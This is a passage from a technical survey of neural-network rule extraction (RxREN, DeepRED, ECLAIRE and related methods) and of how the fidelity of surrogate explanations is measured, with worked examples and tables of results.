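Removing inputs one at a time also misses inputs that can replace each other. Suppose patients' records give temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and a network diagnoses a fever if either reading is high. Removing one reading changes no diagnosis because the other is still there, so both have an error count of zero, although the network depends entirely on temperature.

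The outcome depends on how the program handles ties. The result is good if it removes one reading and counts again, because the other reading's count then rises sharply and RxREN keeps it. The version that Chakraborty and colleagues describe removes both at once. Accuracy then drops sharply, so the program restores both readings and stops pruning, which also leaves in the network any useless input that had a count of zero. The readings get no ranges, because removing only one of them doesn't cause any example to be misclassified, and so the initial rules don't include temperature.

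If the network averages the two readings instead, removing one halves the result and many diagnoses change. The error count therefore depends partly on how the network weights related inputs. This affects LIME less because it switches off several features at once.

### What the successors changed

Several later methods also use ranges, as RxREN does, but calculate them from more examples. Vilone and Longo describe RxNCM, which also uses examples the network classifies correctly. In the loan example, this would give refused applicants their own ranges, which RxREN can't find because setting income or savings to zero only lowers the score.

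Chakraborty, Biswas and Purkayastha, who developed the 2018 method mentioned above, had already combined this idea with an older algorithm, Re-RX, in *Recursive Rule Extraction from NN using Reverse Engineering Technique* (2018). Re-RX first creates rules for discrete features. If a rule is not good enough, Re-RX adds further rules for the cases that rule covers, and it handles continuous features with a linear formula. The combined method, RE-Re-RX, replaces the formula with ranges, which are easier to read. Because it subdivides cases repeatedly, a class is no longer limited to one rule.

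Their next method, ERENNR, uses the outputs of the network's hidden units. After pruning the network as RxREN does, it retrains it with an activation function so steep that every hidden unit outputs either 1 or −1. For each hidden unit, it records the range of every input when the unit outputs 1 and when it outputs −1. It also lists the combinations of hidden outputs that occur in only one class, and turns each combination into a rule about the inputs.

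This last step discards a lot of information. If a combination requires h₁ = 1 and h₂ = −1, an input that satisfies it must lie in the ranges for both. ERENNR instead takes the smallest lower limit and the largest upper limit, which gives a wider range than either unit requires. On Australian credit data, ERENNR reduced 124 combinations to two rules by removing duplicates and useless rules and pruning the rest. Both rules misclassified more than a fifth of the applicants they covered, so ERENNR ran the extraction again within each rule.

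The final rules were right for 86.0% of test applicants, compared with 84.5% for the original network. They contain seven conditions, but four of these hold for everyone, judging by the values in the training data. For example, one condition is "attribute 8 ≤ 1", and attribute 8 is always 0 or 1. The whole set reduces to three questions:

- If attribute 10 is above 0, the class is 0 when attribute 8 is 0, and 1 otherwise.
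- If attribute 10 is 0, the class is 0 when attribute 13 is at most 980, and 1 otherwise.

Counting the rules or conditions would make this explanation seem more complicated than it is.

### How well the rules match the network

The original experiments used six data sets, covering iris flowers, breast cancer, hepatitis, diabetes, radar signals and credit. According to Augasta, each has between 150 and 1,000 examples and 4 to 34 features. On the breast cancer data, RxREN produced fewer rules than the other extraction methods tested.

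Chakraborty and colleagues later measured accuracy and fidelity on 11 data sets, using networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 30 units. The figures are percentages from tenfold cross-validation, and the averages are calculated from them.

| Data set | RxREN accuracy | RxREN fidelity | ERENNR accuracy | ERENNR fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 84.5 | 95.1 | 86.6 | 96.6 |
| Australian credit | 73.8 | 74.8 | 85.5 | 93.2 |
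| Echocardiogram | 93.3 | 91.7 | 96.7 | 88.3 |
| Heart disease | 75.9 | 72.2 | 80.4 | 85.2 |
| Breast cancer | 93.1 | 93.8 | 96.5 | 96.9 |
| Blood transfusion | 76.4 | 98.1 | 76.5 | 98.0 |
| German credit | 67.4 | 69.1 | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| Eye state | 54.7 | 80.9 | 55.2 | 77.9 |
| Diabetes | 70.4 | 67.7 | 76.9 | 86.8 |
| Census income | 83.9 | 94.3 | 84.3 | 94.4 |
| Thyroid | 92.6 | 90.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
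| Average | 78.7 | 84.4 | 82.3 | 88.9 |

ERENNR was more accurate than RxREN on all 11 data sets and had higher fidelity on eight. On four data sets, including diabetes and heart disease, RxREN's rules matched the true answers more often than they matched the network's answers. That is a poor result for rules meant to describe the network, but it is not surprising, because RxREN refines its rules by accuracy.

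Some of the high scores mean little. In a separate test on the census data, with 30% of the examples held back, RxREN's fidelity was 95.8%, but its rules found only 0.09% of the people in the rarer class. The rules put nearly everyone in the common class, and they matched the network so well only because it seldom predicted the rarer class either.

Vilone and Longo ran a harder test, using networks with two hidden layers and 15 data sets, some with many classes, that ranged from roughly 12,000 to 580,000 examples. RxREN's average fidelity was 46%, compared with 70% for Trepan. RxNCM averaged 41%, so adding the correctly classified examples did not help in this test. On the task of recognizing 26 letters, RxREN produced a single rule with one condition and 4% fidelity. C4.5Rule-PANE, which trains C4.5 rules on examples labeled by the network, reached 80% on the same task but needed 13,826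 rules.

These averages may underestimate RxREN as described above. Every rule in Vilone and Longo's RxREN results has exactly one condition, and the census data have four rules but only two classes, so their program doesn't seem to join the ranges into one rule per class. On a two-class marketing data set its fidelity was only 7%, so swapping the two labels would have raised it to 93%. On the census data its fidelity was 70%, far below the 94% that Chakraborty and colleagues measured, although their networks and data preparation also differed. But even a perfect implementation would have only one range per input for each letter, and people write the same letter in more than one way.

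## How does DeepRED turn a deep network into rules?

DeepRED finds rules that predict a network's output from its last hidden layer, then rules that predict that layer from the one below it, and so on down to the inputs. It then combines these rules into ones that predict the output directly from the inputs.

### From one hidden layer to several

DeepRED builds on CRED, a method that Sato and Tsukimoto published in 2001 for networks with one hidden layer. CRED runs the training examples through the network and records the activation values of the hidden units. The tree learner C4.5 then grows a tree that predicts the output class from those values. One path through the tree might give this rule:

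IF h₂ > 0.5 AND h₁ ≤ 0.6 THEN class 1

A reader can't use the rule without knowing what h₁ and h₂ stand for. For each term, such as "h₂ is above 0.5", CRED therefore uses the training examples to grow another tree that predicts from the inputs whether the term is true. Finally, it replaces each term with the rules from that term's tree.

Zilke and colleagues extended this procedure to any number of hidden layers. For each class, DeepRED does the following:

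1. It runs the training examples through the network and records the activation of every unit.
2. It grows a C4.5 tree that predicts, from the last hidden layer, whether the output unit for the class is above 0.5. It converts the tree into rules.
3. It lists the different terms in those rules. For each term, it labels every example by whether the term holds, and grows a tree that predicts this label from the layer below.
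4. It repeats step 3 until it reaches the inputs.
5. Starting from the top, it replaces each term with the rules found for it. After each layer, it deletes impossible rules, such as "i₁ < 0.1 AND i₁ > 0.2", and redundant terms, such as "i₁ > 0.4" in a rule that already requires i₁ > 0.5.

C4.5 chooses the thresholds and may use several for one hidden unit and none for another. DeepRED grows trees only for thresholds that appear in a rule.

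### Combining the rules for XOR

The XOR function outputs 1 when exactly one of two conditions, a and b, holds. A network can compute it with two hidden units. Unit h₁ is on when at least one condition holds, and unit h₂ is on when both hold. The output is 1 when h₁ is on and h₂ is off.

DeepRED grows three trees for class 1, which give these rules:

- The output is 1 if h₁ is on AND h₂ is off.
- h₁ is on if a = 1, or if a = 0 AND b = 1.
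- h₂ is off if a = 0, or if a = 1 AND b = 0.

The rule for the output has two terms, and each term has two possible replacements. That makes four combinations:

| Replacement for "h₁ is on" | Replacement for "h₂ is off" | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | a = 0 | impossible, deleted |
| a = 1 | a = 1 AND b = 0 | a = 1 AND b = 0 |
| a = 0 AND b = 1 | a = 0 | a = 0 AND b = 1 |
| a = 0 AND b = 1 | a = 1 AND b = 0 | impossible, deleted |

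The two remaining rules, "a and not b" and "b and not a", match the network exactly.

A tree grown directly from a and b has the same problem that Trepan had with this function. Every first test has a gain of zero, so a greedy search can't start. DeepRED uses the hidden units to split the problem into three, with one tree for each. The first test in each tree has a gain of 0.31, and a greedy search can solve all three problems.

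DeepRED can also extract rules from the two-of-three network with two hidden units, whose eleven weights and biases looked unhelpful. If C4.5 is given all eight inputs, its trees show that h₁ is on when a and b both hold, and that h₂ is off when c holds together with a or b. The final rules are "a and c", "b and c and not a" and "a and b and not c". They are correct for all eight inputs and have eight terms, two more than the shortest rule set. A network that computed the same function with different hidden units could produce different rules.

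Zilke describes how to extract rules for a single hidden unit instead of the final output. These rules may reveal a feature the network learned during training.

### Why the number of rules can explode

If a rule has y terms and each has z replacements, substitution turns it into zʸ rules. The new rules are usually longer than the old one, so the next substitution turns each of them into even more rules. Suppose every term has three replacements, each with three terms. A rule with three terms becomes 3³ = 27 rules with nine terms each. One layer further down, each of those becomes 3⁹ = 19,683 rules, which makes about 531,000 in total.

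Many of these combinations are impossible or redundant, and deleting them saves much time and memory. But DeepRED has to create the combinations at each layer before it can delete any. *REM* (Shams, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021) analyzed a close relative of DeepRED and found that in the worst case the work grows exponentially with both the number of layers and the number of terms per rule. *NEUROLOGIC* (2025), a rule-extraction paper, notes that layer-by-layer methods typically scale only to very small networks.

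### The original experiments

Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five networks. They trained four of them and built the fifth by hand to compute XOR. They varied the stopping rules for C4.5, the amount of training data and the strength of input pruning. They stopped a run if it took more than 24 hours or needed more than 10,000 megabytes of memory.

| Network | Units per layer | Runs | Finished | Out of memory | Out of time |
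|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 1 or not) | 784-10-5-2 | 21 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Letter recognition | 16-40-30-26 | 36 | 26 | 10 | 0 |
| artif-I | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 11 | 24 | 1 |
| artif-II | 5-10-5-2 | 36 | 23 | 13 | 0 |
| XOR with eight inputs | 8-8-4-4-2-2-2 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 141 runs, 65 (about 46%) failed. Most of these ran out of memory while merging, when there were many rules for the first two layers. Failure is more likely when a network has many inputs, such as the 784 pixels of MNIST. But two thirds of the runs on artif-I also ran out of memory, even though that network has only five inputs.

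Zilke and colleagues compared DeepRED with about the simplest pedagogical method possible, training C4.5 on the same examples, labeled with the network's outputs.

DeepRED's most impressive result was on XOR with eight inputs, where the output depends on whether the number of true inputs is odd. From 150 of the 256 possible input combinations (59%), it extracted rules that matched the network on all 256. The baseline never did better than chance on combinations it had not seen. But DeepRED produced 128 rules with eight terms each, or 1,024 terms in total. Plain if-then rules for this function can't be any shorter, because changing any one input changes the answer.

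DeepRED could work with so few examples because the network was wired to compute XOR for pairs of inputs and then combine the results in pairs. Zilke and colleagues illustrate this with four inputs, for which the examples 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110 are enough. These include every combination of the first two inputs, of the last two inputs and of the two intermediate results, so they cover all the cases each small tree needs.

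A network trained in the usual way may not be organized so neatly. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, trained fully connected networks of the same shape and could not repeat the result. Most of the logic was between the inputs and the first hidden layer, and each rule there depended on most of the inputs. Accuracy on unseen inputs never exceeded 50%. The original result therefore shows that DeepRED can exploit a helpful structure, but not that training tends to produce one.

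The two artificial data sets were meant to show when hidden layers help. In artif-I, the class depends partly on whether x₃ > x₄ and x₄ > x₅. A tree compares one feature at a time with a fixed number, so it needs many tests to approximate a comparison between two features. DeepRED's best rules for the artif-I network had higher fidelity than the baseline's and far fewer terms. Artif-II replaces those comparisons with the condition x₅ > 0.8, and there the baseline was clearly better, with shorter rules and higher fidelity. DeepRED's fidelity was similar on the two networks, so the main difference was that the baseline did much better on artif-II.

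More training data helped on XOR, but it often lowered DeepRED's fidelity on artif-II and letter recognition. Zilke and colleagues did not find out why.

They also tried RxREN's input pruning, which removes inputs the network doesn't need, and allowed it to reduce accuracy by up to 5% or 10%. In eight of 13 cases, DeepRED finished only because of this pruning, and no MNIST run finished without it. Every comparable run with the 5% limit gave fewer terms than the run without pruning. The effect on fidelity varied. On artif-I, the 10% limit gave both the shortest rules and the highest fidelity, but on MNIST it removed too many inputs and fidelity dropped sharply.

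### What is lost at a threshold

A hidden unit can take any value within a range, but a test in a tree records only which side of a threshold the value is on. Trieu and Son (2026), in *xDNN(ASP)*, give an example of what this can hide. They trained a small network on XOR with two inputs, and one of its hidden units had these values:

| a | b | Activation of the hidden unit | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
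| 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 0 |

This unit's value is enough to determine the class, but a tree needs two thresholds to do so because the class is 1 only for the values in the middle. A single threshold at zero, the midpoint of the unit's possible range, would mark the unit as "on" for all four inputs and lose all information about the class.

More thresholds keep more of the information, but each one needs its own tree and adds rules to merge. If the next layer adds two activations, even many thresholds only approximate the result, just as RxREN's rectangle could only approximate the sum of income and savings. Any errors in the trees also pass into the final rules when DeepRED merges the layers.

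### Retraining the network to make extraction easier

González and colleagues proposed changing the network before extracting rules from it. They did this in two ways.

One was to remove connections. Their program sets a weight to zero and retrains the network. It leaves the connection out if accuracy is no more than 1% below its original level, and restores it otherwise. It starts with connections whose neighbors are mostly still in place, so that the removals are spread across the network and few units keep many connections.

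The other was to push the hidden units toward the ends of their range, which they call polarization. The units used the tanh function, whose values lie between −1 and 1. During retraining, each unit adds a penalty to the network's error:

penalty = β · [ρ log(ρ/ρ̂) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂))]

Here ρ̂ is the average absolute value of the unit's activation over the training examples, and ρ is the target, set to 0.99. With natural logarithms, the part in brackets is 0.64 for a unit that averages 0.5, 0.07 for one that averages 0.9, and zero at the target. The program raises β, the strength of the penalty, in small steps and goes back to the last good version if accuracy falls.

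They tested this on 20 Boolean functions, using networks that initially got every input right. One function was true when x₁, x₃ and x₅ all held, or when x₂ held and none of x₀, x₃, x₄ and x₅ did. In the original network, the condition x₅ in the first case was spread over two hidden units, and DeepRED needed nine combinations of inputs to describe them. After both kinds of retraining, one hidden unit stood for x₅ alone, and none of the first-layer units in the rules needed more than two conditions.

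Removing connections generally made the rules for the hidden layers much simpler. But it also concentrated more information in the remaining units, so a single threshold at zero was no longer enough and accuracy clearly fell. When González and colleagues polarized the units before removing connections, one threshold per unit worked about as well as several.

When only 25% of the possible inputs were used for extraction, DeepRED's rules from networks with fewer connections beat ordinary C4.5 on 16 of the 20 functions. Without retraining, DeepRED was not significantly better than C4.5. Reading the hidden layers therefore had no clear benefit until the networks were simplified. Even then, no variant learned the eight-input XOR function well enough to predict unseen inputs.

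Retraining also means that the rules describe the retrained network instead of the original. This isn't a problem for a company that has not yet chosen its network, because it can use the retrained one. But an auditor who has to explain a network already in use can't assume that the retrained copy makes the same mistakes.

DEXiRE, a later method, has the same drawback. It copies the network, replaces the hidden units with ones that are essentially on or off, and trains the copy a little more to recover its accuracy. It then looks for patterns of active units typical of each class, builds rules from them, and translates these into rules about the inputs. It keeps the result short by dropping rules that apply to few examples.

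### Merging earlier, or merging whole rules

REM-D, Shams and colleagues' method, keeps DeepRED's basic procedure but changes the order of its steps. Instead of growing the trees for all layers before merging any rules, it merges after each layer, so it can delete impossible rules and redundant terms before selecting which trees to grow next. It also replaces C4.5 with C5.0, a faster successor that uses less memory.

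Shams and colleagues applied REM-D to networks that classified breast tumors by the activity of about 1,000 genes. For one task, the rules agreed with the network on 92.6% of test patients, with a median of 103 rules. For another, agreement was 88.4%, with 137 rules. But 91% of the patients in the second task had the same type of tumor, so assigning that type to everyone would have been more accurate than using the extracted rules, which were right for 88.6%.

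REM-D must combine the replacements for every term, so its worst case is still exponential. In 2021, *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* introduced ECLAIRE, which avoids these combinations. ECLAIRE finds rules that predict the network's output from each hidden layer separately. For each rule, it then grows one tree that predicts from the inputs whether *all* the rule's terms hold. It collects the resulting rules from all layers and chooses the class by a vote among them.

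A rule with five terms therefore needs one tree instead of five, so there are no results from separate trees to multiply together. With C5.0, the running time grows at most in proportion to dN³m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N the number of training examples and m the largest number of units in a layer.

The shortcut loses some of the benefit of using the hidden units. In the XOR network above, "h₁ is on AND h₂ is off" means that exactly one of a and b holds, so ECLAIRE has to fit a tree to the original XOR problem again for this rule. The rules for class 0 are easier, since "h₁ is off" means that neither condition holds.

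The 2021 paper compared ECLAIRE with REM-D, with a version of DeepRED that uses C5.0, and with C5.0 trained on the network's outputs alone. The table gives fidelity in percent, with the average number of rules in parentheses.

| Task | DeepRED with C5.0 | REM-D | ECLAIRE | C5.0 on outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two features out of ten | 88.1 (9,150) | 88.2 (3,337) | 91.4 (87) | 53.0 (1) |
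| Breast cancer, receptor status | 92.3 (4,141) | 92.3 (1,573) | 94.7 (48) | 93.0 (22) |
| Breast cancer, tumor type | 89.3 (599) | 89.4 (71) | 89.4 (30) | 89.3 (13) |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 81.0 (5,143) | 81.1 (3,617) | 87.4 (396) | 85.4 (58) |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 86.4 (263) | 87.3 (1,183) | 94.6 (1,485) | 94.1 (151) |
| Letter recognition, 26 classes | 4.1 (16,203) | 4.0 (13,144) | 55.7 (1,219) | 60.3 (468) |

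ECLAIRE matched or beat DeepRED and REM-D on every task, usually with far fewer rules. It was also much faster on small problems, taking 4 seconds on XOR versus 391 for DeepRED. On the larger tasks, DeepRED and REM-D could finish within the six-hour limit only if they stopped growing their trees very early, which explains much of their low fidelity there.

The C5.0 results in the last column cast more doubt on the whole approach. C5.0 used no information from inside the network, yet on four of the six tasks it came within two points of ECLAIRE with less than half as many rules, and on letter recognition it did better. Using the hidden layers made a large difference only on XOR.

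Even that difference might have been smaller with different settings or a better tree learner. In this experiment, C5.0 first discarded features that seemed unimportant, and the two features that matter in XOR look useless when considered one at a time. Trained on the true labels, C5.0 reached only 52.6% accuracy. Trieu and Son generated data in the same way and got 84.4% from a decision tree in Weka, a common software package.

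### Leaving the layers unmerged

Trieu and Son's own method, xDNN(ASP), grows trees between layers much as DeepRED does but never merges them. It keeps the rules as a logic program, which a solver can run on any input. For their small XOR network, the program amounts to three steps:

- The class is 0 if a certain unit in the second hidden layer is at most −0.37, and 1 otherwise.
- That unit is at most −0.37 if a certain unit in the first hidden layer is at most 0.22 or above 0.75.
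- The first-layer unit is at most 0.22 if both inputs are 0, and above 0.75 if both are 1.

Without merging, the size of the program grows only in proportion to the size of the network. For the hand-built network with eight inputs, seven copies of the XOR rules from the worked example would be enough, for a total of 56 terms instead of 1,024. But the reader has to follow a chain of conditions on hidden units, most of which have no obvious meaning.

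On XOR data with ten features, the programs classified 92.6% to 94% of test cases correctly, compared with 95.1% to 96.3% for the networks. When the class depended on three features instead of two, the programs' accuracy fell to between 80.7% and 83.4%, while the networks' accuracy stayed above 90%.

Trieu and Son describe these results as high fidelity, but they compare overall accuracy rather than agreement on individual cases. If a network is right 96.3% of the time and its program is right 94% of the time, the two could agree on anywhere from 90.3% to 97.7% of cases. These figures therefore can't be compared with ECLAIRE's fidelity scores.

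Keeping the hidden units in the rules helped Trieu and Son find a smaller network for the harder task. They counted how often each unit appeared and found that only a few of the 128 mattered much. They then trained a network with 10 hidden units, which reached 92.1% accuracy, compared with 91.9% for the large one. The smaller network's program was right 82.8% of the time, almost as often as the larger network's.

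*Bern2Edge* (2026) derives candidate rules from the shapes of the network's activation functions, which the network learns during training, instead of using trees between layers. This ties the rules closely to what the network computes, but the method requires a particular kind of activation function, so it can't explain an ordinary network that has already been trained.

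## How is fidelity measured, and what can a high score hide?

The same surrogate can have perfect fidelity by one measure and mediocre fidelity by another. Its score can also vary a great deal with the test inputs. A reader who sees only "95% fidelity" therefore doesn't know much about how well the surrogate describes the network.

### Four measures

*Label agreement* is how often the surrogate and the network give the same class. It shows how often someone who followed the surrogate would make the same decisions as someone who followed the network, but it ignores how confident the network is. For example, probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same label (Burger, 2026, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*).

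*Squared disagreement* is the average of (g(x) − f(x))², where f(x) is the network's probability and g(x) is the surrogate's. Squaring gives large differences more weight. Burger relates this measure to the Brier score, a standard penalty for forecasts that equals the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Suppose the network gives 0.8, the surrogate gives 0.6, and the event happens 80% of the time. The average penalty is 0.16 for the network and 0.20 for the surrogate. The difference, 0.04, equals the squared disagreement, (0.6 − 0.8)².

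*R²* answers how much better the surrogate is than a constant.

Ribeiro and colleagues used small, readable models to measure *recall of known features*, the share of the model's features that the explanation lists. For other models, researchers often delete the features that an explanation lists and measure how far the output falls. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) applies this test, called comprehensiveness, to language models. The test can give a low score to an explanation that lists a feature the model does use. In the two-of-three network at (1, 1, 1), an explanation that lists only a scores zero, because deleting a leaves b and c in place and the output doesn't fall.

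The measures can rank surrogates differently. Here are four surrogates for the two-of-three network, scored on all eight inputs:

| Surrogate | Label agreement | Squared disagreement | R² | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 + 0.5(a + b + c) | 100% | 0.06 | 0.75 | 3 of 3 |
| 0.25 + 0.5a | 75% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1 of 3 |
| Output whatever a is | 75% | 0.25 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Output 1 only if a, b and c all hold | 63% | 0.38 | −0.5 | 3 of 3 |

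The equal-weight formula gets every label right, but its R² is only 0.75. The two surrogates that use only *a* give identical labels, but the second has a lower R² because its predictions are fully confident even when they are wrong. The last surrogate includes all three conditions and still predicts worse than a constant, so an explanation with perfect recall can still get the rule wrong.

Whether a higher or lower fidelity score is better varies between papers. *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as the average loss between the surrogate and the model, so lower is better, and calls this somewhat paradoxical.

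### How a constant answer can score 95%

Suppose a network refuses 95% of loan applicants. A surrogate that always answers "no" agrees with it 95% of the time and explains nothing. A decision tree with 96% agreement removes only one in five of the disagreements that the constant answer leaves, even though its score looks excellent. RxREN's rules for the census data, discussed earlier, have this problem because they put nearly everyone in the common class.

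A score therefore needs a reference predictor, a simple alternative tested on the same inputs. Burger's Target-Model Skill (TMS) builds this into the formula:

TMS = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

Here D is the squared disagreement with the network f, g is the surrogate and r is the reference. A perfect copy scores 1, a surrogate no better than the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. With yes/no labels, D is the share of disagreements, so the tree in the loan example has a skill of 1 − 0.04/0.05 = 0.2 relative to always answering "no". If the reference is the network's average output on the test inputs, TMS equals R².

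A skill score depends on the choice of reference as much as on the formula. In Dancey's test on the Iris flowers, the extracted tree agreed with the network 97.0% of the time, which is a skill of about 0.95 relative to a constant answer. Its skill is zero relative to the C4.5 tree trained on the true labels, because that tree agreed with the network just as often. A readable model trained directly on the data is harder to beat than a constant answer, and comparing against it tests whether copying the network achieved anything.

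### Large errors close to the explained input

A local surrogate should be most reliable near the input it explains. Burger tested this on an artificial problem with two features, whose two classes form interlocking half-moons. The target was a neural network with two hidden layers of 50 units. Burger chose 50 inputs where the network was almost undecided, with a probability between 0.49 and 0.51. For each input, Burger drew perturbations from a bell curve centered on it, with a standard deviation of 1 for each feature, then fitted a logistic regression to 3,000 of them and scored it on another 4,500.

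| Distance from the input | Share of perturbations | Squared disagreement | Target-Model Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| Whole neighborhood | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The reference for TMS was a constant, the network's average output over the perturbations used for fitting. Near the input, the squared disagreement between the surrogate and the network was twice the overall figure. At the input itself, the surrogate's probability was off by 0.19 on average, so where the network gave 0.50, a typical surrogate gave about 0.31 or 0.69. The overall score doesn't reflect this because nearly four fifths of the perturbations were far from the input, where the surrogate did better. Fitting the surrogate to the network's probabilities instead of its labels made almost no difference.

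The size of this effect may not be typical. Burger chose inputs on the decision boundary, and the surrogates did not use LIME's distance weighting. But with only two features, it is unusually easy to sample near the input. With ten features and the same bell curve, fewer than two perturbations in a billion would fall within 0.3 of the input. An overall score would then contain almost no information about the input's immediate surroundings.

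### Fidelity depends on the inputs

The overall score is an average of the errors in each region, weighted by how many test inputs fall there. Changing the mix of inputs changes the score, even if the surrogate and the network stay the same. The formula "a or b" matches the two-of-three network whenever c holds, and half the time when c doesn't hold. If a and b each hold half the time, independently of each other and of c, its label agreement depends only on how common c is:

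| Share of inputs where c holds | Label agreement of "a or b" |
|---|---|
| 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 55% |

All three scores are correct, but each measures fidelity on a different evaluation distribution, meaning the inputs used to score the surrogate and how often each occurs. This distribution can differ from the one used to fit the surrogate. Someone who wants to know how a network treats realistic applicants should score the surrogate on such applicants, and someone studying hypothetical changes needs inputs with those changes.

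The difference matters most when a network is given inputs unlike those it was trained on. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small language models to match opening and closing brackets. They then simplified part of each model, for example by reducing some of its internal vectors to four dimensions. On bracket patterns like those in training, the simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original still got almost everything right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it, so someone who trusted the simplified version would have expected mistakes that the original didn't make. Another simplification did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so someone relying on it would have missed some of the original's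 mistakes.

Testing a surrogate only on familiar inputs carries the same risk, although these simplified models are not readable surrogates like a tree or a rule set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still lists this risk as an open problem for safety checks, because the original may contain a mechanism that the simplified copy lacks.

### Perturbations that describe impossible people

Researchers often score a local surrogate on perturbations, some of which could never occur. Burger measured how many, using five numerical features (age, education, capital gain, capital loss and weekly working hours) from the Adult dataset of US census records. For each of 250 people, Burger made 5,000 perturbations by adding random noise, then checked them against simple physical constraints, such as that age, gains and losses can't be negative and working hours can't exceed 168 a week.

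Of these perturbations, 72.9% broke at least one constraint, because most people have no capital gains or losses and random noise makes a value of zero negative half the time. At least one of the two features therefore becomes negative 75% of the time for these people. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help, and 73.2% of those perturbations were impossible. When Burger instead drew from the 150 most similar real records, none were impossible.

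Ignoring correlations between features can cause a different fault, by producing combinations that are possible but very unusual. In breast cancer data, a tumor's radius and perimeter are almost perfectly correlated. When Burger varied them independently, 66.4% of the perturbations were unusual, meaning that they were farther from the real examples than 90% of a held-back sample. When the correlation was preserved, only 11.7% were. For radius and texture, which are weakly correlated, preserving the correlation made little difference, with 7.5% unusual without it and 7.3% with it.

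The 73% figure does not apply to LIME in general. Burger also ran LIME's own sampler on six features from the Adult data set, excluding capital gains and losses, and only 0.2% of the perturbations broke a physical constraint. Another 4.5% described people whom the data set excludes, such as those aged 16 or under. Burger had also switched off LIME's bins, which by default limit how far a sampled value can stray.

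Unrealistic perturbations can dominate a fidelity score. Suppose 73% of the test inputs are impossible, and the surrogate agrees with the network on 99% of those but on only 75% of the realistic ones. Its overall fidelity is then 92.5%. Unrealistic perturbations don't prove that a surrogate is wrong, though, and someone testing how a network handles strange inputs may want them.

### Different weights with the same fidelity

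Burger's last experiment tested whether the sampling affects the explanation itself. The model was a random forest trained on six features from the Adult dataset: age, weekly hours, type of employer, marital status, occupation and family relationship. For each of 250 people, Burger drew 1,500 samples from the 150 most similar training records and fitted LIME's weighted linear formula to them.

Burger then shuffled the values within columns, which keeps each feature's values the same overall but changes the combinations. For example, if the samples include a married 50-year-old and a single 20-year-old, shuffling might produce a single 50-year-old. Burger scored all the formulas on the 50 most similar people in a held-out set.

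| Sampling | Squared disagreement | Error at the explained input | Distance between weights | Top feature changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole records | 0.0064 | 0.043 | – | – |
| Whole records, drawn again | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 0.019 | 8.0% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.0064 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 16.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 0.048 | 17.6% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 0.060 | 20.4% |
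| LIME's own sampler | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 0.247 | 90.0% |

The last two columns compare each set of weights with those from the first row. Shuffling all the data columns changed the most important feature for one person in five but hardly changed fidelity. Redrawing the samples changed the most important feature for 8% of people, so random variation accounts for part of the effect. Fidelity alone gives no reason to prefer one of these explanations to another.

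For example, if a and b are always equal in the test inputs, the two-of-three network's output always equals both of them. The rules "output a" and "output b" then both have 100% fidelity, although they give different reasons for the output. Only inputs where a and b differ can show that neither is the whole rule.

LIME's own sampler did clearly worse on both counts, but the comparison is uneven because that sampler draws from the whole training set, while Burger scored the formulas on people similar to the person being explained. The samplers also differ in several other ways, so Burger does not attribute the result to any single difference. On these similar people, 18% of the outputs from LIME's formulas were below 0 or above 1 and so couldn't be probabilities, which is another sign of a bad fit.

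### The conflict between fidelity and accuracy

Every score so far has compared the surrogate with the network. Researchers who extract rules usually report accuracy as well, and aim for high values of both. In *Rule Extraction*, Zhi-Hua Zhou (2004) argues that this is sometimes impossible. When the network misclassifies a test example, the rules can't match both the network's answer and the correct one, so they lose either fidelity or accuracy.

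Every mistake by the network therefore costs the surrogate one or the other, which sets a limit:

surrogate's fidelity + surrogate's accuracy ≤ 1 + network's accuracy

Fidelity and accuracy have to conflict only when their sum reaches this limit. On the heart-disease data, the limit was 184.5%, because the networks were 84.5% accurate. Trepan's trees had a fidelity of 94.1% and an accuracy of 81.8%, which add up to 175.9%. The trees could still have improved on both measures by correctly classifying cases that the networks got right and the trees got wrong.

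Zhou argues that whether to prioritize fidelity or accuracy depends on the purpose. Someone who wants an accurate, readable classifier is extracting rules *using* a network and should ignore fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network is extracting rules *for* it and should ignore accuracy. In the second case, Zhou considers rules that are more accurate than the network undesirable, because they don't show how the network works.

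Accuracy is still worth reporting for that second purpose, because a surrogate that is more accurate than the network must not be reproducing some of the network's mistakes.

### A faithful copy without the network's advantage

High fidelity also doesn't guarantee that a surrogate captures what made the network worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to networks that predict numbers. One network predicted people's medical insurance costs. Its linear surrogate had an R² of 0.92 when compared with the network, but did much worse at predicting the true costs:

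| Model | R² against the true costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model trained on the data | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

The network outperformed the ordinary linear model because it captured non-linear patterns, which a linear surrogate has to leave out. These patterns made up only a small part of the variation in the network's output, so the surrogate's fidelity stayed high without them.

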